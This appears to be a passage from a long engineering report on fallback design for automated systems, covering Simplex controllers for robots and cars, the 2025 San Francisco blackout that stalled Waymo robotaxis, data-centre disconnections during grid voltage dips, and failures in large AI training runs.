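Independent checks protect the telescope's equipment by rejecting unsafe commands, but the health monitor tests only whether the remote model responds, not whether its answers are good. A permissible but poor choice, such as the wrong exposure during a solar flare, could pass every check and waste an observation that the old rules would have made correctly. The telescope could therefore perform worse than its older automation, despite the argument that these checks and the continued availability of the older scheduler make this impossible.

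Agents that share a decision can fall back on the last one they made together, instead of handing control to a simpler decision-maker. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) proposes this for agents that separately manage computing jobs, power, cooling and network routes across data centres. If they lose contact with their coordinator, each keeps to the last configuration that worked for all of them.

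Freezing prevents actions that are reasonable separately but harmful together, as when one agent moves jobs to a site while another reduces its cooling. However, it also slows the system's response. A cooling setting that suited the site at 3 a.m. may be too weak by the afternoon, so a frozen system still needs local temperature limits that can override the setting. Cruzes offers a design but no measurements, so the design's benefit is untested.

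### Why stopping is not always safe

Stopping is a safe fallback for a robot arm bolted to the floor, but not for every machine. A car that stops in the fast lane risks being hit from behind, as a remotely driven car does, and its passengers may have to get out among traffic. A walking robot that freezes in mid-step falls over. If a care robot loses a sensor while lifting a patient out of bed, locking its joints leaves the patient in the air, and cutting its power may drop them.

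*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots, argues that the minimal risk condition depends on the task and the machine. A care robot holding a patient should lower them onto a stable support. A robot holding a hot object should put it down, and one in contact with a person may need to reduce its force or withdraw slowly. The software has to track which task is in progress, because the same arm can be safe to stop when empty but unsafe to stop when loaded.

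A learned controller can carry out some of these responses itself. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) trains robot models to imitate a scripted holding position in prohibited tasks, after checking that holding is suitable for the task. Such training can make the model's behaviour safer, but it can't replace a separate fallback, because a fault that affects the model may also affect the behaviour it has learned.

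### What fail-operational design adds

A machine that can't stop immediately has to keep some functions working until it reaches a safe state. For example, if a car needs, say, 20 seconds to cross to the hard shoulder after a fault, its steering, braking, computing, sensing and power must work for that long. Engineers usually duplicate the equipment for these functions. They might fit a second power supply on separate wiring, a second computer with a simpler driving program, and enough extra sensors to detect the lanes the car must cross.

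Duplicate parts help only if one fault can't disable both. Suppose each of a car's two computers fails on 1 trip in 10,000. If the failures are independent, both fail on 1 trip in 100 million. If both computers draw power from a supply that fails on 1 trip in 100,000, they fail together about that often, which is 1,000 times as often as with independent failures. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists clocks, processors and calibration among the other things that seemingly separate sensors may share.

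Copies of one neural network make the same mistakes, so the backup program should also have a different design from the main one, as in the Simplex architecture. It can be much simpler because it only has to handle the next 20 seconds.

The reserve must also be available when the fault occurs. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that a machine accept a task only if it has the resources both to finish it and to recover from a failure. A robot with enough charge to lift a patient should still refuse if it could not lower them after its main supply failed.

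### Loss of the monitor

If the monitor in a Simplex system fails, the high-performance controller runs without protection. A strict design requires an approval signal from the monitor in every control cycle and switches to the simple controller when none arrives. This also covers a monitor that crashes without an error message. However, every fault in the monitor then interrupts normal service, even when the high-performance controller is working well.

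Whether the strict rule is right depends on how dangerous the fallback is. Suppose the unprotected controller makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, and an emergency stop injures someone once in 1,000 stops. Running the controller for 10 more hours is then as risky as one emergency stop. Under these assumptions, a car that has just lost its monitor should drive to the next exit instead of stopping on the motorway, but it shouldn't begin a new trip. The calculation fails if the monitor and the controller share a cause of failure, such as a voltage dip that disturbs both computers, because losing the monitor then makes it more likely that the controller is faulty too.

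The choice is easier when the simple controller can continue the task, as it does in the robot that Jäger and colleagues tested. If the monitor fails, the system then slows down instead of stopping. For monitors that run on a remote server, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that force limits, collision protection and similar safeguards stay on the machine and keep working without the monitor.

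A monitor must respond in time for the fallback to be useful. Jäger and colleagues timed their decision module over 81,749 control cycles on the physical robot. It took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, out of the 50 milliseconds available. They can't yet explain the gap between the average and the maximum, so a cycle could take longer than the worst they observed.

### Returning to normal operation

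If a system uses the same threshold to enter and leave its fallback, small fluctuations can make it switch back and forth. The usual remedy is hysteresis, which sets a stricter condition for leaving the fallback than for entering it. Jäger and colleagues hand control back only when the robot is well inside a smaller region around the path. Changing the size of this inner region made no systematic difference in their simulations, probably because it was already far from the switch point.

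The telescope does the opposite, leaving normal operation after three failed calls in a row and returning after one successful call. If half of all calls fail at random, three failures in a row take 14 calls on average and one success takes two, so the telescope leaves normal operation and returns about every 16 calls. Requiring five successes in a row to return would lengthen this cycle to about 76 calls. Frequent switching may do little harm to a telescope, but each switch could jolt a vehicle.

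Even with hysteresis, a robot with a faulty steering program can recover under its simple controller, return to the faulty program and drift off again, because hysteresis doesn't ensure that the fault is gone. Jäger and colleagues injected only 5 to 10 faults per configuration, but in one configuration the simple controller took over 28 times on the physical robot. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* therefore adds two conditions for resuming work: the problem has been resolved, and whoever is responsible has renewed the machine's permission to continue. It also recommends limiting automatic recovery attempts, since each one can add wear or delay. Language-model agents need similar limits on how often they retry a failed tool.

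The fallback can also leave a learned controller in a situation that its training did not cover. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) warns that corrections from a safety filter can push a robot model away from the behaviour in its training demonstrations, and proposes collecting more varied demonstrations. Without these, the system may return to normal operation in a situation where its main controller is least reliable.

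### Measured protection and its cost

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of a safety fallback in a driving simulator. The researchers made a learned driving system miss a stationary obstacle by replaying commands from an empty road. A separate safety layer used lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and a geometric method guaranteed to detect obstacles above a certain height. If the learned system missed a critical obstacle, the safety layer braked to a full stop. A second version of the safety layer also used the learned system's lane detection to ignore or respond mildly to obstacles outside the car's lane. Each test had ten runs.

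| System | Runs with a collision, obstacle in lane | Routes completed, obstacle beside lane | Average time for completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 | 10 | 10.5 s |
| With safety layer | 0 | 1 | 15.3 s |
| With safety layer and lane data | 0 | 7 | 15.1 s |

The safety layer prevented every collision, but without lane data it also stopped the car for a harmless obstacle in nine runs out of ten. In another simulator, the safety layer sent the obstacle's position to a route planner, which could then change lanes early. The car completed 29 of 39 routes that had an obstacle in its lane.

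Using lane data creates a new way to fail. If the learned system misplaces the lane and misses the obstacle, the safety layer may dismiss a real danger. Bansal and colleagues show that the risk in this case is at least as high as with the simpler safety layer, though no higher than with no safety layer. They treat lane and obstacle detection as independent because neither uses the other's output. But both rely on the same sensors, and snow could hide the lane markings and degrade obstacle detection at the same time. Their guarantees assume working sensors and stationary obstacles, and their tests took place in clear daylight, so neither shows how the design performs under most of the changes that make a fallback necessary.

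There is less evidence from physical machines. Jäger and colleagues put their Simplex system around a neural network that had learned to drive the robot from human demonstrations. In three runs on an urban test track, the robot stayed within 0.42 m of its path, and the simple controllers took over about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds. The takeovers therefore reduced performance only slightly, but three runs are too few to show how often the system would fail.

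For robot arms, *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) tested a filter that simulates a robot model's proposed movements and chooses a safer one if it predicts a violation. On a set of ten long simulated tasks, the share of runs in which the robot finished its task fell from 88% to 83%, but the share in which it finished without breaking a safety limit rose by 19.5 percentage points. This means that without the filter, the robot finished its task but broke a safety limit in at least 24.5% of all runs. The filter is far too slow for a real robot. When it predicted a violation, it took 5 to 8 seconds on average to respond, while the robot carries out each decision in a quarter of a second.

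Learned filters don't need an exact simulation, but they lack the proof that makes Simplex attractive. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), filters that interpret camera images and written safety rules reduced collisions in two simulated tasks, grasping and wiping, but the robot still collided in 46% to 72% of runs.

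## When a whole fleet falls back at the same time

Engineers usually judge a fallback by its effect on one machine. A driverless taxi that stops at a confusing junction and sends staff a request for advice may hold up a few drivers for half a minute. If 200 taxis do this within a few minutes, each working as designed, they can block junctions across a city, and the staff who could release them get more requests than they can answer.

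Suppose each of 800 cars needs help 1% of the time (illustrative figures), so on average 8 need it at once. If the cars need help independently of one another, more than 20 will need it at once less than 0.01% of the time, so 20 staff are almost always enough. If a blackout raises the 1% to 30%, an average of 240 cars will need help at once. An operator could not estimate this number from ordinary days, even with years of records. Engineers use the term common-cause failure when several units fail together because they share a dependency, in this case working traffic signals.

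### The San Francisco blackout

The power cut of 20 December 2025 began with a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E. It affected about 130,000 homes and businesses, according to Fortune (2025). Waymo (2026) gave its account in a January filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, and the city replied in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026). *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (Mass Transit, 2026) contains the mayor's text messages to the company. The table combines the filing, the reply and the messages.

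| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic signals go dark |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts to recall some cars because its own facilities have lost power; emergency dispatchers begin to call its hotline |
| 4:00 p.m. | Waymo tells a newspaper that its service is still running |
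| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out; a stopped Waymo car delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor texts Waymo's co-chief executive that a car is blocking a fire engine |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | Reports of stopped cars to the city reach their peak |
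| 8:24 p.m. | The executive replies that all the locations are clear |

According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo executives told city supervisors on 2 March 2026 that the cars had coped with the dark junctions at first. They said the backlog formed only in the evening, after the cars had met many more of these junctions. A car that had asked for confirmation stayed where it was until somebody answered. Waymo says this had worked in smaller outages.

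Waymo's hotline for emergency services was overloaded too. Dispatchers made 31 calls to it, lasting 2 hours and 36 minutes in total, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. When a fire broke out near Grant Avenue, the city sent driverless-car companies two electronic messages, at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m., telling them to avoid the area. A Waymo car blocked the avenue anyway, and at 5:53 a dispatcher was still on hold to report it.

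Waymo described the December blackout as a "novel challenge", but the hotline had also failed six months earlier. On 8 June 2025, according to SFMTA, dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text.

Waymo also plays down the early afternoon in its filing, reporting no notable issues in the first hours. But a car was in the firefighters' way at 2:20 p.m., and dispatchers were calling the hotline about two hours before requests surged. The backlog explains the evening's problems much better than these early ones, which seem to have been few.

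### Reconciling the counts

News reports gave very different numbers for the blackout, partly because they counted different things.

| Count | What it measures |
|---|---|
| More than 7,000 | Dark signals that Waymo cars crossed that day |
| 1,593 | Stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, from noon to 11 p.m. |
| 829 | Waymo cars that operated in the area at some point in those hours |
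| 62 to 64 | Cars that people had to retrieve |
| 42 | Separate incidents that people reported to the city, from 2 p.m. to midnight |

There were 1,593 stops among the 829 cars in the area, an average of almost two per car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) summary of the hearing both incorrectly report these stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars.

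CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that 63 cars stopped in intersections, while SFCTA gives 63 as the number of manual retrievals. SFCTA's account fits Waymo's data. The company says that over 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, which leaves at most 63 that did not. A spokesperson told KQED that Waymo's roadside crews or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that police or firefighters retrieved two. Some of these cars had parked out of the way of traffic, and many of the cars that did block a junction later drove off, so 63 is a poor measure of how many junctions the fleet blocked.

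Subtracting the 1,593 stops from the 7,000 crossings would also be wrong, because a car that waited three minutes at a dark signal and then crossed counts in both figures. The stops include cars held up by congestion or another stationary vehicle rather than by a dark signal. Even if every stop had been at a dark signal, at most about 23% of the crossings would have involved a long stop.

The 1,593 stops of at least two minutes add up to at least 53 hours. Waymo declined to tell the supervisors how long the cars had obstructed traffic, so the true total could be far higher. According to CPUC's *Reporter's Transcript* (2026), the company at first claimed that even the number of stops was confidential. It published the number three weeks later.

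The city counted 42 incidents, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The 42 are surely an undercount, because city staff put emergencies ahead of paperwork. Seven of the incidents blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency crews recorded that they had moved Waymo cars in at least four incidents, while Waymo knew of two.

A quarter of the incidents involved several Waymo cars. Fast Company magazine later studied hundreds of pages of records from San Francisco, Austin and Phoenix. Six cars blocked one junction at Fisherman's Wharf and seven blocked a road at Alamo Square, according to *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, GSMinfo's Ukrainian summary of the investigation.

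### How the queue for remote help grows

KQED reports that Waymo employs 70 remote assistance staff for about 3,000 cars across the country, or one for every 43 cars. If all 70 were on duty and each needed 30 seconds per request (illustrative figures), they could clear 140 requests a minute. They would keep up with 130 requests a minute, but at 200 the queue would grow by 60 a minute and reach 600 after ten minutes, when a new request would wait 4.3 minutes (600 / 140).

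The queue reaches 280 requests in less than five minutes. At that point the wait passes two minutes, which is when the state counts a stop. If requests drop to 100 a minute after the first ten minutes, the staff need another 15 minutes to clear the queue.

A real queue would grow more slowly than this, because a waiting car doesn't reach another dark signal. If 829 cars send 200 requests a minute while all are moving, then 580 moving cars send 140, which the staff can handle. The queue then levels off, but only because about 250 cars, or 30% of the fleet, are standing in the street.

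Crowded junctions take longer to assess, which lengthens the queue. At 45 seconds per request, the same staff clear only 93 a minute. It is also unclear how many people were working. CBS News reports about 70 on duty at any given time, whereas KQED and The Voice of San Francisco give 70 as the whole team. If only a third of the team were on shift, they would clear about 47 requests a minute at 30 seconds each. Waymo's filing gives neither the number of requests nor the time each one took, so nobody outside the company can calculate the real queue.

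The order in which staff answer the cars' requests also matters. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted that some of the stopped taxis were blocking others. If five cars are lined up at a junction, the fourth can't use its permission to proceed until the first three have moved. A system that treats each car as independent may still answer the fourth first. Smith suspected that managing requests poorly could cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone. Waymo told the March hearing that it had since created a triage system for operational problems, though SFCTA's summary doesn't describe how the system ranks them.

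### Other explanations

CBS News reported that the 5G network failed and the cars lost contact with their base. Smith had raised the same possibility before Waymo explained the backlog. A complete loss of service is hard to reconcile with that backlog, because requests can pile up only if they get through. Individual cars may still have lost their connection in places, and the published counts can't rule this out.

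Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests at dark signals itself, as a precaution during its early deployment, and it announced a change to them three days after the blackout. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, blamed regulation. He told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without cellular service, but that "we required there to be a 5G connection". But a rule that a car must have a connection doesn't require it to ask for confirmation at a dark signal. Riggs's argument that the cars needed more freedom to act without a human check is stronger, and the backlog suggests the same.

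Waymo's managers also suspended the service late, almost six hours after the first signals went dark and about 55 minutes after the requests surged. By 3 p.m. they knew the power cut was affecting the company's own buildings. But the cars were coping at that stage, and PG&E's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, told the supervisors that the company didn't cancel trips at once because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations.

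That reasoning holds for the early afternoon but not for the hour after 5 p.m., when passengers were sitting in cars that couldn't proceed. The backlog stopped them, and the late suspension added to the backlog by leaving more cars on the road.

Smith suggested another cause, that the staff answered but the cars rejected their advice. San Francisco's deputy fire chief told the supervisors that remote operators sometimes cannot move a stalled car. This could account for some of the 60 or so retrievals, but Waymo has not given a breakdown.

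### Wuhan, fireworks and floods

Remote servers can be a shared dependency too. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go driverless taxis reportedly stopped in Wuhan, and some reports blamed a cloud fault. If that is correct, the cars lost a service that all of them used. Extra assistance staff would have made little difference if they worked through the same servers. The fleet would instead need cars that can do more on their own, or a second set of servers that doesn't fail with the first.

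On 4 July 2026, after a fireworks display at the Golden Gate Bridge, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic near the Presidio, a large park in San Francisco. Some ran out of battery and had to be towed, according to *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*, an incident register entry from The Machine Record. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, describes cars that idled until their batteries were flat and blocked traffic for hours. Waymo said that congestion had disrupted its normal operations.

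A stationary electric car still has to power its computers, sensors and air conditioning. If these draw 3 kW and the battery has 10 kWh left (illustrative figures), the car can stand for 3 hours and 20 minutes. On an ordinary evening, 10 kWh is ample for the drive to a charger. Waiting is the usual fallback, but in a four-hour jam it drains the battery, so the car can no longer pull over, which is the next fallback.

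The cars in the jam were on the same road and had similar charging routines, so their batteries ran low at the same time. Unlike the substation fire, the display was scheduled in advance, so Waymo could have kept cars with a low charge away from it. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the mayor contacted the state about Waymo's part in the jam. San Francisco now has electronic fences that keep robotaxis away from large events, according to GSMinfo.

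Floods led to another pause in service on 18 November 2026. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that the pause began at around 11 a.m., after cars had blocked flooded junctions. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* names two places where cars got stuck and reports Waymo's statement that it had tracked the storm in advance and reduced its fleet before the pause.

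Waymo seems to have withdrawn cars earlier than in the blackout, although it still didn't fully pause service until cars had stopped in the road. A storm is an easier test of early withdrawal than a substation fire, because storms are forecast. Neither the fireworks nor the flood was a power cut, so neither tested the software that Waymo changed after December.

### More authority on board

The software change helps more than any other remedy that needs no extra staff, because it reduces the number of requests. Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout, and cars there send fewer requests to confirm dark signals. In the queue example, a 30% cut brings 200 requests a minute down to the 140 that the staff can clear, and a 50% cut brings them down to 100.

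Letting cars cross without human confirmation removes a check on their mistakes. If a car misjudges one crossing in 1,000 on its own (again an illustrative figure), 7,000 crossings would produce seven mistakes. The cars also run the same software, so if one misjudges a type of junction, the rest probably will too. Weighing this risk requires knowing how often staff told a car not to cross, which Waymo's filing doesn't report. If they almost always said yes, the confirmations added delay and little safety.

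The blackout mark presumably reaches the cars over the network, so it might never arrive in an earthquake that cuts both power and phone service. A car that has just passed three dark signals in a row could infer the blackout from those signals instead.

The cars also need a better fallback for when they get no answer. They could wait for, say, 20 seconds and then either cross as at a four-way stop or pull in at the kerb. Smith suggests that a system should not count as Level 4 if it merely pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't. Pulling in works best before the street fills up, because there may be no free kerb to reach in a solid traffic jam.

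### Leaving the street in stages

Suspending a service stops new trips but leaves the cars on the road. Waymo told its cars to park and then brought them back to its depots in waves. Reports to the city still peaked in the two hours after the suspension, although some may have been about cars that had stopped earlier.

A general recall can create a second surge of requests. Suppose 400 cars each pass ten dark signals on the way home and ask for confirmation at half of them, making 2,000 requests in total. If these arrive over ten minutes, staff receive 200 a minute and the queue starts to grow again. Spreading them over 40 minutes lowers the rate to 50 a minute, which the staff can keep up with.

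The cars also all depended on the depots, and some of Waymo's facilities had lost power too. A video that Mass Transit describes shows Waymo cars sitting outside a depot in the Mission District amid what the narrator calls "absolute mayhem". It is therefore usually better for most cars to park nearby while a few at a time return to the depot. Parked cars must not stand in front of fire stations or on evacuation routes, so the company needs to choose parking places with the city beforehand. It also has to monitor the cars' batteries.

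### Reserve staff

A company could keep enough people on call for a blackout. In the queue example, keeping up with 200 requests a minute would take 100 staff, 30 more than on an ordinary day. The extra staff would have little to do most of the time and would need regular practice to be useful. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, has called for federal rules to guarantee backup remote operations, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

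Waymo says it can add staff as demand rises, but it gave the supervisors no figures for surge staffing. The need for staff also grows with the fleet, because twice as many cars in the same blackout send about twice as many requests, provided the software hasn't changed.

Some supervisors objected that part of the remote team works in the Philippines. Distance has one advantage, because a power failure in San Francisco can't cut power to an office in Manila or Arizona. But it also means the connection between the car and the person passes through more networks. However many remote staff there are, they can't help a car that has no connection.

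Physical help also runs short. Calls from the city's transport control centre to Waymo about stuck cars have averaged about 20 minutes, according to Futurism's *Beta Tested*, which draws on Fast Company's records. If routine calls take that long, there is little spare capacity for a day when many cars stall at once. One idea at the March hearing was to pay workers from delivery companies such as DoorDash to help stalled cars. They might be able to close an open door or clear a blocked sensor, but a car that has to be towed still needs a truck that can get through traffic.

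### Suspending early

Waymo has also installed an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. In the queue example, waits exceed two minutes within five minutes, so the alert helps only if somebody acts on it almost immediately. A manager who needs 55 minutes to decide will be too late at any plausible alert threshold.

Automatic suspension would be faster, but false alarms would strand passengers during small outages that the cars could have handled. A company can reduce this problem by refusing new trips as soon as the alert sounds and letting current trips finish. The number of cars on the road then falls without anyone having to get out in the dark. If the average trip takes 15 minutes, most of the cars are empty within half an hour and can park before the evening traffic builds up.

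SFMTA wants companies to rehearse such decisions with the city, on paper and on the road, and to revise their plans as their fleets grow. A rehearsal could include a failure of the phone network, which Waymo's alert, its blackout mark and its remote staff all presumably depend on.

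## What a power failure does to AI computing

The cars in San Francisco carried their own batteries, but the data centres that train and run AI models draw power continuously from the grid. Most power disturbances they experience are much shorter than a blackout. When lightning or a fallen branch short-circuits a transmission line, the voltage drops across the surrounding region until circuit breakers disconnect the line, often within a tenth of a second. Engineers describe the dip by its duration and the share of normal voltage that remains.

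### From the grid to the server

An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) sits between the grid and the computers. It is a set of batteries and power electronics that takes over when the incoming voltage is poor. In the classic design, a rectifier turns the grid's alternating current into direct current and an inverter turns it back. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026), a preprint that reviews 160 documents on how large computing sites respond to grid disturbances, compares three designs.

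| Design | Normal operation | During a dip |
|---|---|---|
| Double conversion | All power passes through the rectifier and inverter, with a battery between them | The battery makes up for whatever the rectifier can't draw, so the supply to the computers stays the same |
| Eco-mode | Power bypasses the converters | The UPS detects the dip and takes over within a few milliseconds |
| In-rack batteries | Each rack of servers has batteries on its direct-current supply | The batteries carry the servers for tens of seconds |

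Double conversion gives the steadiest supply but continuously wastes some energy in the converters. Eco-mode avoids most of that waste, but the dip reaches the servers for a few milliseconds, during which their power supplies have to run on the charge in their capacitors. In-rack batteries protect only the racks, and backup generators have about a minute at most to start. Operators can switch some UPS units between double conversion and eco-mode, so the same building may respond differently to the same dip on another day.

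In measurements, computer equipment dropped out when the voltage fell to about 50% to 70% of normal, depending on how long the dip lasted. Cheerla cites guidance that planners who don't know a site's settings should assume it will switch to backup power if the voltage stays below 70% for 20 milliseconds, which is little more than one cycle of a 60 Hz supply.

Staying connected during a voltage dip also strains the equipment. Servers draw nearly constant power, and power is voltage times current, so the current rises as the voltage falls. Cheerla describes a US site of about 200 MW that stayed connected when its voltage fell to 50% of normal. The current at its switchboard doubled from 1,400 to 2,800 amperes. The higher current heats cables and converters and lowers the local voltage further.

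If a voltage dip is too deep, too long or one of several in a row, the uninterruptible power supply (UPS) switches the computers to battery power. The batteries only have to last until generators take over, which happens if the grid does not recover soon. The generators then typically have to run for at least 20 to 30 minutes, so a dip of a tenth of a second can take a site off the grid for half an hour.

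### A safe fallback that unbalances the grid

Data centre owners have good reason to switch to batteries at the first sign of a problem with the grid supply. Switching has little downside for them, whereas a server that drops out can stop a job running on thousands of others. But the grid then loses, without warning, a customer that uses as much power as a town. Power plants keep producing the same amount, so their generators speed up and the grid's frequency rises. The voltage rises too, because less current flows through the lines. A single site makes little difference, but every site near a fault gets the voltage dip at the same moment, much as the dark traffic signals affected all of Waymo's cars, so many sites can switch to batteries together.

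On 10 July 2024, a fault on a 230 kV line in Northern Virginia led to the loss of about 1,500 MW of data-centre load. Circuit breakers reconnect a line automatically after a short pause, because many faults clear by themselves. This one didn't, so the attempts to reconnect the line produced six voltage dips in about 82 seconds. *Incident Review Large Load Loss*, from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, describes the loss as "customer-initiated", meaning that the sites' own equipment disconnected them. It also says that grid operators had not anticipated the loss. The grid's frequency rose to 60.047 Hz, according to POWER Magazine, and the load stayed disconnected for hours.

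Many sites count dips and switch to backup power after a set number. In February 2025, the same region lost about 1,800 MW, most of it after the third dip. A site in Ohio stayed connected through four dips below 90% because its software counted them differently. Some owners have since changed their settings to count only dips below 85% that last more than a tenth of a second.

The largest loss so far came at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, after another 230 kV fault in Virginia. Wharton (2026), of PJM, which operates the grid in much of the eastern United States, reports in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* that about 3,800 MW moved to backup power. This time there was only one fault, and the grid's protection cleared it correctly. According to PJM, 2,970 MW left because the voltage dipped, and another 1,099 MW left because it then rose too high. These add up to 4,069 MW, so the 3,800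 MW total may be a net figure that includes other changes in demand.

The second wave means a site that tolerates dips well can still disconnect from the grid because its neighbours did. Engineers who test one site at a time would miss this.

PJM was supplying almost 100,000 MW at the time, so it lost less than 4% of its load, and the frequency rose only to 60.092 Hz. A smaller grid would have more trouble absorbing the same loss. In Ireland, single faults have removed up to 52% of the connected data-centre load. The computers probably kept working in most of these events, since the reports describe a switch to backup power rather than an outage.

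### Rules for staying connected

Ride-through means staying connected and continuing to operate during a short disturbance in the power supply. Song, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *From Grid to Chip*, compared nine grid operators and found that five required ride-through from large loads. PJM, which serves Virginia, did not, although the state has 11,300 MW of data-centre capacity in operation, far more than any other region they compared.

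On 4 May 2026, NERC issued its most urgent type of alert, telling grid companies to take seven actions on matters such as modelling, commissioning and protection settings, and to reply by 3 August. Owens (2026) points out in *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds* that the alert is not an enforceable standard. On 16 July, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to file mandatory standards by the end of the year and a plan for further ones by 1 March 2027. The 3,800 MW loss occurred six days after FERC's order.

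NERC's board adopted the first standards on 26 October. They were written to cover computing sites of 50 MW or more that connect at 100 kV or above (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). In November, NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). PJM filed its ride-through provisions alongside a plan to connect large loads faster. The provisions are meant to guard against "future incidents like the one that occurred July 22, 2026", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. NERC's standards become enforceable only if FERC approves them.

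How much load a 50 MW limit covers will depend largely on what counts as one site. The February 2025 loss involved 44 transformers at 18 substations, an average of about 41 MW per transformer. The limit covers most of that load if each campus counts as one site, but could miss much of it if each connection counts separately.

Since 1 August 2026, a Texas rule has required large sites to stay connected for a quarter of a second at 20% to 50% of normal voltage, and for half a second at 50% to 80%. They must then return to at least 90% of their earlier demand within 2 seconds. A site can do this if it uses only its batteries, but not if it has moved to generators for 20 minutes. In a short dip, a site can therefore meet both its owner's aim and the grid operator's if it waits before moving to generators.

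Repeated dips are harder to handle because each one drains the batteries and raises doubts about whether the grid will recover. Cheerla's comparison lists no provision for repeated dips in the Texas rule, although they were the trigger in 2024. A draft rule in Ontario would require sites to ride through two disturbances within 30 seconds.

Owners usually show that they comply by simulating their site. Cheerla found no case in which engineers had finalised a model of a particular data centre and then successfully tested it against a later disturbance. One team compared a standard model with recordings of real dips. With default settings, the simulated current was off by 22% in a shallow dip and by 112% in a deep one. Refitting the model to each dip separately reduced the errors to 6.6% and 9%, but this doesn't show how well the model would predict a new dip.

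### Voltage support for a 1 GW site

Engineers can also try to keep the voltage up so that fewer sites disconnect from the grid. Liu, Liu and Hou (2026), in *Can STATCOM and UPS-Based Voltage Support Mitigate Fault-Induced Reductions*, simulated two ways to do this for a 1 GW AI data centre on a small test grid. One uses a STATCOM, a separate device that injects reactive current, which raises the voltage but delivers no net energy. The other uses the site's own UPS rectifiers, which draw less power during a voltage dip, let the batteries supply the rest, and use their spare capacity to inject reactive current.

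In the simulation, the rectifiers stop drawing power if the voltage stays below 70% for 10 milliseconds. The table shows how long they stopped after a nearby 100-millisecond fault.

| Fault | No support | STATCOM | UPS control | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (about 73% of normal voltage at the grid connection) | 93 ms | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deeper | 135 ms | 135 ms | 0 | 0 |
| Severe | 232 ms | 280 ms | 232 ms | 282 ms |

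UPS control handled deeper faults, but it does so by drawing less power from the grid. In the mild fault, the site's demand fell to about 400 MW with UPS control and only to 696 MW with the STATCOM. Demand recovered faster with UPS control, passing 90% of its normal level within 0.4 seconds. With the STATCOM alone, some auxiliary equipment that had no UPS tripped and stayed off, so demand was still below 90% when the simulation ended more than 4 seconds later.

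Neither method helped much in very deep dips, partly because a STATCOM's output falls with the voltage. At about 50% and 30% of normal voltage, the two methods together raised the voltage by less than one percentage point. The site's demand fell to 3.5 MW and 1.3 MW respectively, so the grid lost almost the whole gigawatt of load.

Even then, the batteries kept the computers at or above about 96% of their normal power, but all the auxiliary equipment tripped. If that equipment includes the cooling, the servers will soon have to slow down or stop, even though their own power supply never failed. Liu and colleagues did not model the grid's frequency or test a real site.

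### Why one failure stops a training run

A training run can disturb the grid even without a fault, because thousands of processors work and pause in step. The Virginia utility Dominion recorded a swing in demand about every 2.5 seconds, which at first looked like a grid stability problem.

Working in step also makes training fragile. A large model doesn't fit on one graphics processor (GPU), so each GPU in a group holds part of it. Each group uses different examples to calculate how the model's parameters should change. The groups then average their results, and none can begin the next step before it has the average. If one GPU stops, its group can't finish, and all the other groups wait.

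Meta's 2024 training run for Llama 3 used 16,384 GPUs and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every 3.1 hours. With eight GPUs per machine, the run used 2,048 machines, so if each interruption came from one machine, the average machine failed about once every nine months. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a shorter interval of 2.78 hours for Llama 3. That would mean about 466 interruptions, so the figure probably includes planned ones.

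Operators limit how much training progress a failure erases by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters and the other values needed to resume training. After a failure, they replace the faulty machine, load the last checkpoint and repeat the training steps done since it was saved.

### How often to save

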